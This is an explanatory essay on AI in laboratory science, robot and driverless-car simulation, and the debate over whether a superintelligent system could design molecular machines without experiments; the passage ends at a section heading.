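In August 2026, researchers from Google and Duke University reported growing three semiconductors, each a single molecular layer thick, on the first attempt with settings chosen by AI. The materials were molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think model adapted the recipes to the laboratory's constraints within minutes.

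The growth method is chemical vapor deposition, in which hot gases react and leave a thin film on a surface. The result depends on many settings, and laboratories usually find good ones by trial and error. Haozhe Wang, who leads the Duke group, says in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (Sun, 2026) that his students had expected to spend several more months reading papers and testing settings. That estimate is the only baseline for the time saved, because nobody ran a conventional search alongside the AI's.

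The AI could draw on many published recipes, because researchers had already grown all three materials. Wang's group combined those papers with a description of its own equipment, so that the model could look for settings that would work in that particular furnace. The description matters because the group found that many good published results depend on one laboratory's modified equipment and habits. Other laboratories may not be able to repeat the published recipes for MoS₂, a concern that *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (2026) examines in a systematic review of MoS₂ and gold nanoparticles.

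So the model still needed experiments, and it made good use of ones that other people had done. That is valuable, because human researchers struggle to reconcile dozens of conflicting papers. Wenbin Kang, an engineer at City University of Hong Kong, told Sun that conventional self-driving laboratories need many experiments to get a good result, while this system infers settings directly from the model's existing knowledge. If the result holds up, he expects a difference of orders of magnitude.

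Three successes in three attempts can't establish a high success rate. A method that works only 37% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all three attempts. The three materials are also chemically similar, so a recipe that suits one is likely to be a good starting point for the others.

The same project had more difficulty with an MXene, one of a family of layered metal carbides, which Wang's laboratory had never made. The AI first suggested replacing titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with air, with a fairly stable powder. It then generated more than 200 recipes. The researchers still needed about 25 experiments, which may well be fewer than a human would have needed, to see the peaks they expected from the material. They have not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

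Coscientist, an earlier and similarly named system built at Carnegie Mellon University, also carried out a reaction that was already well known. Stoughton's *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* describes how it planned and ran this complex reaction correctly on its first try. The reaction's inventors had won a Nobel Prize for this kind of chemistry.

### A laboratory with a digital copy of itself

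Wang's group had to supply the facts about its own equipment. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto system that gathers many of these facts itself. It starts from photographs of a laboratory, model numbers and the software connections to each device. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then build a digital twin, a simulation of that particular laboratory that they keep updating from observations. The agents look up each instrument's dimensions, model its doors and drawers, and correct its position by comparing camera images with rendered views of the twin.

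The agents first plan a robot's movements in the digital twin, where collisions cause no damage. Movements through open space usually transfer directly to the real robot. Gripping a plate or sliding it into an instrument requires accuracy to within about a millimetre, which the twin can't provide, so the robot experiments with these steps on the real equipment, using cameras and force sensors. To load one instrument, the robot had to unlock a spring-loaded drawer and pull it open. The agents had to revise both the model of the drawer and the movements after physical trials.

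In the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. It wrote a program of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, and a robot arm then moved the plate to a sealing machine and an optical reader in 19 stages. The experiment was an ordinary grid of four acidity levels and two sets of ingredient ratios, 48 combinations in all. The brightest sample was at pH 10, the highest level tested, and was still getting brighter when the measurements ended after eight hours. Better conditions may therefore lie outside the grid. The AI saved engineering work, but finding the best recipe would take a second round of experiments.

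The twin also helped predict when liquids would reach the end of a long tube. The agents calibrated a flow model on sensor measurements and tested it on 12 runs not used for fitting. Each run lasted five to ten minutes, and the predictions were within 1.4 seconds. When the agents programmed a 45-second pause, the liquid took 94.48 seconds to pass the outlet, compared with a prediction of 94.60. These results are good validation of the model for acetonitrile with the reactor's lamp off, but a thicker liquid, or a reaction that gives off gas, would need new measurements.

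### Faster thinking or fewer trials?

The time a project takes depends on how many cycles it needs and how long each one lasts:

total time = number of cycles × (thinking time + physical time)

If a project runs for 100 cycles, each with 2 hours of thinking and 8 hours of physical work, thinking takes up 20% of the total time.

| Change | Cycles | Hours per cycle | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
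| None | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 100 | 8 | 800 | 1.25 |
| Physical work takes half as long | 100 | 6 | 600 | 1.7 |
| A tenth as many cycles | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A tenth as many cycles, but thinking takes five times as long | 10 | 18 | 180 | 5.6 |

Infinitely fast thinking would make this project only 1.25 times faster, while choosing experiments well enough to need a tenth as many would make it ten times faster. An AI that thinks much more slowly but chooses better experiments can still finish far sooner.

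The 20% figure is only an example. At Duke, the AI needed only minutes to adapt a recipe, so a faster AI would have made little difference. In Toronto, however, the agents' cycle of reasoning, writing code and checking the outcome was too slow for the chemistry. The team therefore had the agents turn each successful procedure into a fixed program, which runs without AI unless something unexpected happens.

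Running trials in parallel also saves time. Ten furnaces can run 100 trials in 10 cycles, but the software has to choose each batch of ten before it knows any of their results, so some trials will turn out to be unnecessary. If the project then takes 150 trials, it needs 15 cycles, or 150 hours, which is still much faster than running 100 trials one at a time.

Some physical work comes only at the end, and a shorter search doesn't reduce it. If a 1,000-hour search is followed by 200 hours of final checks, reducing the number of cycles tenfold cuts the project from 1,200 hours to 300, a fourfold speedup. Wang's group still has to do such checks on its MXene by confirming its structure, testing its stability and repeating runs.

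### Jams, misreadings and other people's furnaces

Robots still need a lot of help. According to Scientific American, a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the A-Lab, and the robots can't always restart it. The system then alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) describes a new laboratory for heat-shield coatings. A professor there says a key challenge is making the different stages run reliably, especially where robots combine liquids with hot furnaces.

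Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without reporting an error, which is worse than a failure that stops the work because the agents couldn't tell failure from success. In another case, the cameras did not show how far a needle should go into a vial, so a human operator had to help. Agents sometimes repeated the same disagreement until a person stepped in. DeepTech's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) notes that the newer demonstrations still need human supervision and on-site checks.

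Misread measurements can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose the X-ray software in the furnace example had missed half of the product at 850 °C and reported 40% purity instead of 80%. The score for 800 °C would have fallen to 24, and the chemist's next trial would have been at 600 °C. Her model treated every measurement as exact. She could allow for noise in the model and repeat surprising results, though this would require extra trials. The A-Lab's first paper illustrates the risk, because the lab's software accepted compounds that human experts later disputed.

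A laboratory may also measure the wrong thing accurately. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites a robotic search for battery electrolytes that conduct well. The team followed the search with tests in complete cells, because good conductivity alone doesn't make a good battery.

A laboratory's success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Li (2026), in *我国科学家实现二维量子材料异质结“AI造”*, reports on a Chinese robot that stacks sheets of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, at a precise angle. The robot made about 100 stacked structures of one kind in some 200 hours. It also made 44 attempts at a more demanding kind, which can superconduct. After selection and further processing, the team measured 16 devices at very low temperatures, and 9 superconducted, which is 56% of the devices measured and 20% of the attempts.

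Even a reliable recipe may fail on another machine. Bastiman and Lorente (2026), in *AI and the future of epitaxy*, set out to find the best growth conditions for gallium nitride, a semiconductor used in LEDs, on one machine and reproduce them on others. Their company sells software for this purpose, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but their diagnosis agrees with Wang's. Operators haven't written down much of the necessary knowledge, such as the quirks of a particular furnace, so an AI can't take it into account. The data that are recorded are scattered and use inconsistent units.

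### How cheap can experiments get?

Optimists expect robots to make experiments so cheap and plentiful that failures matter much less. Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells in tiny wells. Ginkgo's system can operate more than 100 pieces of equipment, and the company's chief executive, Jason Kelly, says scientists can order an experiment in the evening and have data in the morning. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, has noticed that people who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions. The arithmetic above leaves out this benefit, which could also reduce the number of cycles.

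Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that great discoveries are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments, so he wants AI that reasons better about what to test. He aims to reduce the number of cycles in the formula.

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT who has built such systems, is more cautious. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026), he argues that AI has already sped up the design of molecules and that the bottleneck is making and testing them. A complex molecule can take months or years to synthesize, and the molecules that AI ranks highest often disappoint once they are made. He describes today's best autonomous laboratories as "fenced-in explorers", which work quickly and reliably but can test only what their equipment allows. He doubts that they can reach the molecules people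 need most. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made a similar complaint about automation that follows fixed scripts, and the Toronto system is an early attempt to overcome that limitation.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to its progress in biology. A computer can check a candidate solution to a mathematical problem at almost no cost, so an AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and they often give only part of the answer.

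The two camps are mostly thinking of different experiments. The optimists are largely right when thousands of samples fit on small plates and a camera can read the results, and trying many options can then work better than choosing carefully. Coley's argument is stronger for a molecule that takes months to make, because a wrong choice wastes those months. Better AI would help most with these slow experiments, if it can avoid the wrong choices, but there is also the least data for it to learn from.

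Coley doesn't think the bottleneck is permanent. He hopes that requesting a physical experiment will eventually be about as convenient as requesting a long simulation. Ginkgo already offers a basic version of this service, in which scientists anywhere can submit an experiment, get a price and have robots run it. The company gets a handful of new inquiries a day.

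## Robots and driverless cars that practise in simulation

In the Toronto laboratory, a robot arm could rehearse its movements through open space in a digital twin, but it had to learn to grip a plate and open a drawer on the real equipment. Robot makers face the same problem on a larger scale. A robot's controller (researchers usually call it a policy) is the program that turns camera images and sensor readings into movements. Many controllers get months or years of simulated practice before they move a physical machine, and then they often perform worse than they did in simulation. Engineers call this drop the sim-to-real gap. Makers of driverless cars also use simulation because the accidents that matter most are so rare that road tests alone would take too long to measure how often they happen.

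### Where the gap comes from

Robots learn to walk and balance mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries movements and gets a numerical reward for the ones that work. This takes a huge number of attempts, and most of the early ones end in a fall. A physical robot would soon break, and somebody would have to stand it up after each fall, whereas thousands of simulated robots can practise at once without breaking. *Part II* of an online survey of humanoid robots reports that one popular simulator, MuJoCo Playground, computes about 200,000 steps a second on a single chip. If each step covers a fiftieth of a second, that is more than an hour of practice for every second of computing. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes a system that played more than 140 years of simulated soccer against itself before it played in the real world.

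To see how such practice can go wrong, take a robot arm that slides a puck across a table towards a target 50 cm away. The distance the puck travels depends on its launch speed v, the friction coefficient μ and gravity g:

distance = v² / (2μg)

The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.3, so the controller learns to launch the puck at 1.72 m/s. If the real table has a coefficient of 0.4, the puck stops after 37.5 cm.

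Friction is hard to simulate accurately because it changes with dust, wear and moisture. Contact in general is a weak point because most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and simplify the forces between them, while a real fingertip flattens and sticks a little. Motors also respond late. An arm moving at 1 m/s with an unmodelled delay of 30 milliseconds travels 3 cm before a command takes effect, which is enough to miss the handle of a cup. Cloth, cables and plastic bags can bend in countless ways, so simulating them takes many more parameters and much more computation than simulating rigid objects.

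Cameras add noise and blur. When the organisers of RoboColiseum, a simulated robot competition, degraded the images, the scores of all four language models fell, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

Training can make these errors worse. If a flaw in the simulated physics lets a robot gain speed by shaking its feet, reinforcement learning will probably find that trick, which will fail on a real floor.

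### Four ways to narrow it

**Measuring the robot.** Engineers calibrate the simulator by weighing the robot's parts, sending test commands to its motors and adjusting the simulated friction, damping and delays until the simulated motion matches the recorded motion. As with the falling ball, the two can match even when the simulator's settings are wrong. If a puck stops at 37.5 cm, the friction coefficient could be 0.4, or it could be 0.3 with the arm launching the puck 13% more slowly than commanded, so engineers need to measure the motor separately.

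Domain randomization sets friction, weights, delays and lighting to new random values at the start of each practice run. A controller that works across all these simulations is more likely to work in the real world, but it needs to be able to react. If friction varies between 0.2 and 0.4, a launch at 1.72 m/s sends the puck anywhere from 37.5 to 75 cm, so no single speed is right for every table. A controller with a memory can learn from a first slide of 37.5 cm, raise the speed to 1.98 m/s and hit the target.

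This method became famous in 2019, when OpenAI's robot hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The training program widened the ranges of the randomized settings whenever the controller did well. The physical hand solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time and easier ones 60%. But very wide ranges tend to produce slow, cautious movements, and varying the friction does not prepare the controller for an effect that the simulator leaves out.

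The motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot developed at ETH Zurich, contain springs and are hard to describe with equations. In 2019 researchers there recorded how the motors responded to commands and trained a small neural network to predict the resulting forces. They then replaced the motor equations in the simulator with this network. Using a controller trained in the corrected simulator, the real robot ran 25% faster than its previous record.

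In 2025 a team from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA applied a similar idea to a humanoid in a project called ASAP. They trained a controller in simulation, ran it on the real robot and recorded the results. They then replayed the same commands in the simulator and trained a network to adjust the commands until the simulated robot moved like the real one. They retrained the controller with this correction in the simulator, then ran it on the robot without the correction. Because the network learns the correction from recorded movements, it is most reliable for movements similar to those.

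The last step is fine-tuning on hardware, in which the controller practises on the physical robot or trains further on recordings from it. This can compensate for errors nobody has identified. Teams keep it short because practice on hardware is slow and can break the robot, which are the problems simulation was meant to avoid.

Simulated practice is still the usual way to teach robots to walk. For handling objects, many developers now rely more on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn largely from recordings of real robots, where the contact forces are real and so contain no simulation error.

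General language models can control robots too, and in 2026 they became much better at it. Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested them on simulated robots and a real four-legged one in *Claude plays robotics* (2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot controllers, ahead of every specialised design. On that index, the best controller's relative ability rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. But most of the real-robot tasks the index tracks remain unsolved.

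These changes make simulation less necessary for training and more useful for testing. Genesis AI's *The role of simulation in scalable robotics* explains why the company keeps simulated data out of its first stage of training for now. If a controller is trained and tested in the same simulator, a better score may only mean that it has adapted to that simulator's quirks.

### Testing the simulator

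To find out whether a simulator is a good test, researchers run the same controllers on the same tasks in both worlds and compare the success rates. Suppose they get these results:

| Controller | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 52% |
| C | 55% | 54% |

*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the two usual measures. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, and here it is 0.96. It ignores a constant error, so a simulator that rated every controller 20 points too high could still score 1. The other measure, rank violation, counts pairs of controllers ranked in the wrong order and weights each pair by the real difference between them. The simulator puts C above B, although B is really 5 points better. Someone choosing a controller would still have picked A, but B and C each count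 as an error of 0.05 and A as zero, so the average is 0.033.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) point out in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that hand-written simulators often do badly on such comparisons. They and others have replaced the hand-written physics with a video model, which takes the current camera image and the robot's next action and generates the images that should follow. The controller responds to these images with another action, and so on until the attempt ends. A second AI model then assesses from the video whether the robot succeeded. The video model learns how towels move from recordings, so nobody has to specify a towel's friction.

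Simulated tests can agree very closely with physical ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight controllers in a video model and compared the results with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on tests with physical robots. The correlation was 0.989, and the ranking was nearly the same. The evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end chip, or one hour on 100 of them.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six controllers over 540 matched sessions, 90 per controller. The correlation was 0.983, and the average rank violation was only 0.002. This test was easier in one respect, because the video model received the sequence of actions from each session. The controllers didn't have to react to generated images, so a small flaw in an image couldn't affect their actions.

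High correlations are also easier to get when the controllers range from very bad to very good. A developer usually wants to know whether this week's version is 3 points better than last week's, and a correlation across six or eight controllers is little help with that. Even the real success rates are uncertain, since a rate near 50% measured over 90 trials has a margin of error of about 10 points.

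Video models also tend to overestimate success. They are trained on many successful grasps, so when a gripper just misses a cup, they may show the cup rising anyway. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this tendency. Based on a line fitted to its baseline model's results, a controller that really succeeded 10% of the time would score about 18%, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would score about 91%. Extra training to make the video follow the robot's actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the "real" results came from a conventional simulator, so the improvement still needs checking on physical robots.

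*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, a study from March 2026, used physical robots, with 20 starting positions for each of four tasks. Its simulated scores were slightly too high but correlated strongly with the real ones. All the starting positions came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the study covers only familiar situations. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on known controllers may misjudge one that moves into new situations or benefits from a flaw in the model. A much better controller is likely to do one or the other, so developers need to repeat the comparison with real robots as their controllers improve.

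### A simulated 61% and a physical 96%

In results from November 2026, the language model GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid, and a physical humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models sorted car parts with 96% success. The difference between these success rates doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap or show that robots do better in reality, because the robots, tasks and controllers were all different.

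Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the simulated test, in which language models controlled a Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, which accounts for 30 of its 61 successes. Every model could walk to a goal without disturbing any packages. But the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

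The test compares the models fairly across a broad set of ten tasks, with a known number of trials and clear rules, such as pouring at least 150 ml of water through a coffee filter while spilling at most 5%. Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeded 43 times, is too large to be luck. The test can't show how often Astra would succeed with a physical G1, since nobody has published the matching trials. The real rate could be lower because of friction and delays. It could also be higher on some tasks, such as laundry, where the models may have failed partly because simulated cloth is harder to grip than real cloth.

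There is some evidence from physical tests that language models can handle real objects. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) let the earlier GPT-6 Astra control a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Toropov had to adjust the setup because the model responded so slowly, and each attempt cost about $5.

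Parada (2026) announced the model behind the factory result in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It moved metal brackets from bulk containers into sorted ones in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The friction, lighting and delays were real, so no simulator error could have inflated the result. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line.

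The 96% figure is limited because it covers a single task and DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 80 to 99.9%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate would be between about 95 and 97%. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each bracket counts as one attempt and a set has ten brackets, only about two thirds of the sets would be free of errors.

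Success rates vary widely by task. In DeepMind's other tests, the same model closed a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup 75% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). An Apollo robot running the previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, as humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports. Mercedes-Benz has good evidence that a robot can sort its brackets, but it would need new trials before giving the robot another job.

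### Three hundred million miles

Dropping a bracket is cheap, so a factory can simply count the failures. Deaths on the road are too rare for that. If they occur at a constant rate r per mile and independently of one another, the chance of driving n miles without one is

chance of no deaths = e^(−rn)

If deaths occur at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, so rn must be at least ln 20, or about 3. The upper limit on the rate after n miles without a death is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. Ruling out a rate above one per 100 million takes about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take almost 14 years to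 drive that far.

A single death makes the test longer:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to rule out more than one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Even a safe car can easily fail a test that requires driving 300 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

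Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the company changes the software, unless it can show that the new version is at least as safe. Companies update their software far more often than every 300 million miles, so they need another way to check each version.

### Simulating what rarely happens

The simplest way to test driving software in simulation is to replay recorded drives with the new software controlling the car. This works well until the software drives differently from the original car. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind will drive straight through it, because a recording can't react. Engineers therefore replace the recorded road users with models of drivers and pedestrians that respond, and they need to validate these models too.

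They can then make an ordinary situation more dangerous step by step. Suppose a car cuts in ahead of a driverless one while travelling 10 m/s more slowly. To avoid a collision, the driverless car must brake at

deceleration = (speed difference)² / (2 × (gap − speed difference × reaction time))

A driverless car travelling at 10 m/s with a reaction time of half a second has to brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop within 20 m, which is easy. To stop within 12 m it needs 7.1 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but usually not on a wet one. To stop within 10 m it needs 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage. A computer can simulate thousands of such variations overnight. When the braking needed is close to the limit of the tyres' grip, whether the simulated car stops in time depends on the tyre model, which engineers can check on a test track.

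To turn such results into a crash rate, they add up all the situations:

crashes per mile = Σ (how often the situation occurs per mile × share of simulated cases that end in a crash)

For example, if a certain kind of cut-in happens once every 100,000 miles and one in 10,000 simulated cases ends in a crash, that kind of cut-in adds one crash per billion miles to the total. That rate is too low to measure on the road, but a few hundred thousand simulations can estimate it. The frequency of each situation still has to come from real traffic, and the total leaves out any situation that nobody thought of.

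In 2021, Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, tested its software in simulations of real accidents. Its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with the software. It avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of the 39 in which it replaced the other driver. Avoiding most of the first group is unsurprising, because the software doesn't speed or drive drunk. The second group is a better test of its skill, but the result depends on how well the simulation represented what the car's sensors would have detected.

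Learned simulators can now generate those sensor readings. In February 2026 Waymo presented one, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces matching camera images and laser measurements, even for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a mixed system, OmniDreams, in which a video model generates the sensor readings and a simulator called AlpaSim uses conventional physics to handle the traffic and the motion of the vehicles. The video model therefore doesn't determine whether two cars collide, which matters because video models tend to show successes that wouldn't really happen. There are hardly any recordings of elephants in the road to compare with, so engineers can test whether the driving software responds sensibly to one but not whether the simulated sensor readings are accurate.

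Regulators who accept simulated tests want evidence that the simulator is credible. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles list five things to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the intended use. The manufacturer has to verify the code, estimate the uncertainties and compare simulated results with physical tests. Predicting braking well on dry asphalt doesn't qualify a simulator for tests on snow. These requirements are close to what the National Research Council asked of anyone who calls a model validated.

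### Waymo's road record

Waymo has now driven far enough for its road record to test those methods. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026).

Injury crashes are common enough to measure well. If human drivers would have had 1,000 of them over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 180, and chance would shift that number by only about 15% either way. The comparison depends on which human drivers Waymo chose as comparable, but that choice is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

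The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because average drivers would have caused only about three over 270 million miles. It also isn't obvious which deaths to count. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

An average can also hide a specific problem. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas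 where it had offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Fortune reports that Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

The DMV's order and the 82% are compatible. Waymo opened freeways to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably driven on city streets. Also, a car that drives into a closure usually does no harm, but it could hit a worker, and that danger shows up in crash statistics only after someone is hurt.

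The repetition is more worrying than the incidents themselves, because Waymo had already faced a restriction and made corrections after similar incidents on 18 May. Whatever tests it used to check those corrections, in simulation or on the road, did not reveal that the problem would come back. Waymo hasn't published the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether its simulated closures were too tidy or left out the layouts that confused the cars, or whether the tests showed a small failure rate that the company accepted.

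The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, which is roughly true of human drivers. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as the three cars that entered one closure did. The fleet's miles therefore provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes, and one faulty update can affect every car at once.

EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo will continue testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars. By the rule of three, Waymo would have to test a new fix on about 3,000 different closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. Simulation could stage that many in a day, but passing them would be weak evidence unless the simulated cones, signs and police cars varied as much as the real ones.

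## Could a superintelligent system skip the experiments?

Every AI system described so far relied on physical tests, either its own or other people's. Some researchers expect that a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than the best humans at almost every kind of thinking, would need very few. Their standard example is molecular machines, which are devices made of individual molecules that could build other things, including copies of themselves. Living cells are full of natural ones, made mostly of protein. Nobody has designed a general-purpose artificial one, and it may not be possible. Researchers disagree about whether a superintelligent system could produce a working design using only existing data and computation.

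*Thinkism*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, gave an early answer of no. It quotes a forecast in which a new AI works out how to design proteins within hours and has a working molecular device within days. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". Experiments on living cells take days to years, and he doubts that anyone could discover how a cell ages just by reading the literature. He argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would need a collider to learn anything new about particles. He expects AI to speed up science, but thinks experiments will often set the pace.

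### Getting more out of each test

The argument that a superintelligent system would need few tests starts with the laws of physics. Atoms and molecules follow the Schrödinger equation, and no undiscovered particle or force is likely to matter in a machine at room temperature. In principle, the system could calculate how such a machine would behave from the laws we already know.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this question in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that even a civilisation of brilliant, fast-thinking AIs would sometimes have to wait for results. But they argue that more thinking can replace many tests, because earlier observations often already contain the answer. An AI could also find faster tests, run many cheap ones at once, or combine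 several questions in one experiment and untangle the data afterwards.

Combining tests can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds glows under ultraviolet light. A chemist numbers them from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each mixture gives one digit of the glowing compound's number, 1 if the mixture glows and 0 if it stays dark. The chemist can run these ten tests at the same time, instead of running up to 1,000 separate tests. The method fails if the compounds react with one another.

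Combining cheap, unreliable tests can also give a reliable result. If each test is right 80% of the time and the tests err independently, the majority of nine is right 98% of the time. If the tests share a bias, nine are hardly better than one. Five machine-learned potentials, for example, all underestimated the density of gallium arsenide.

The supplement's boldest suggestion is to skip some tests by building a device that works whichever hypothesis is true. Its example is the GPS satellites, whose engineers provided for clocks both with and without the correction from Einstein's theory of relativity. It also points out that people already think harder when tests are expensive. Software developers try things out constantly, while the builders of a space probe put years of work into getting it right before launch. (They also test its parts heavily on the ground.)

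Einstein is the supplement's main example of how much a good thinker can extract from old data. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. The supplement argues that careful thinkers could see Einstein was right without waiting for the eclipse.

The match with Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for general relativity, because the theory has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to produce it. But Einstein was looking for a law, and designers of molecular machines already know the laws they need. They lack thousands of particular facts, such as how strongly one molecule sticks to another in water. Calculating such facts from the laws can take an enormous amount of computation, even when the laws are simple to write down.

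### Parts that nobody has measured

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligent AI would need new measurements to build molecular machines. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because each chip has been extensively tested and behaves predictably when used as specified. Molecular machines have no comparable set of tested parts. According to the post, experiments on unrelated things would not provide the missing information, because most of what the AI needs to learn is specific to the molecules involved.

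Even ordinary engineering relies on measured properties. In a passage quoted by one commenter, Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing, writes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel; engineers look it up or test a sample. He concludes, optimistically, that incomplete knowledge may be enough for a design that doesn't depend on the missing facts, since people built bridges long before they could calculate stresses.

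Yudkowsky replied to the post by citing protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and in 2008 people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict that shape. He had claimed only that it could predict the shapes of proteins chosen to fold predictably. Later, AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that was far from superintelligent, predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general. He argues that the post's style of reasoning would have ruled this out too.

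AlphaFold shows that a problem can be solvable even when its exact physics is hard to compute. It predicts protein structures without simulating the quantum mechanics of folding, using patterns it learned from measurements. Chaotropy's *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* points out that crystallographers had spent decades determining protein structures one at a time before a model could learn from them. There is no comparable archive for artificial molecular machines. Commenters under the post add that AlphaFold is still unreliable for some parts of proteins, such as long loops. They also note that predicting a protein's shape is easier than predicting how proteins interact, and a designer of molecular machines needs to know both.

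AlphaFold shows that an AI can get much more out of a large body of data than people expected. It is less clear how well this carries over to molecules unlike any in the data. The potentials trained on the interiors of crystals, for example, did much worse on surfaces and thin necks.

### The seventh power

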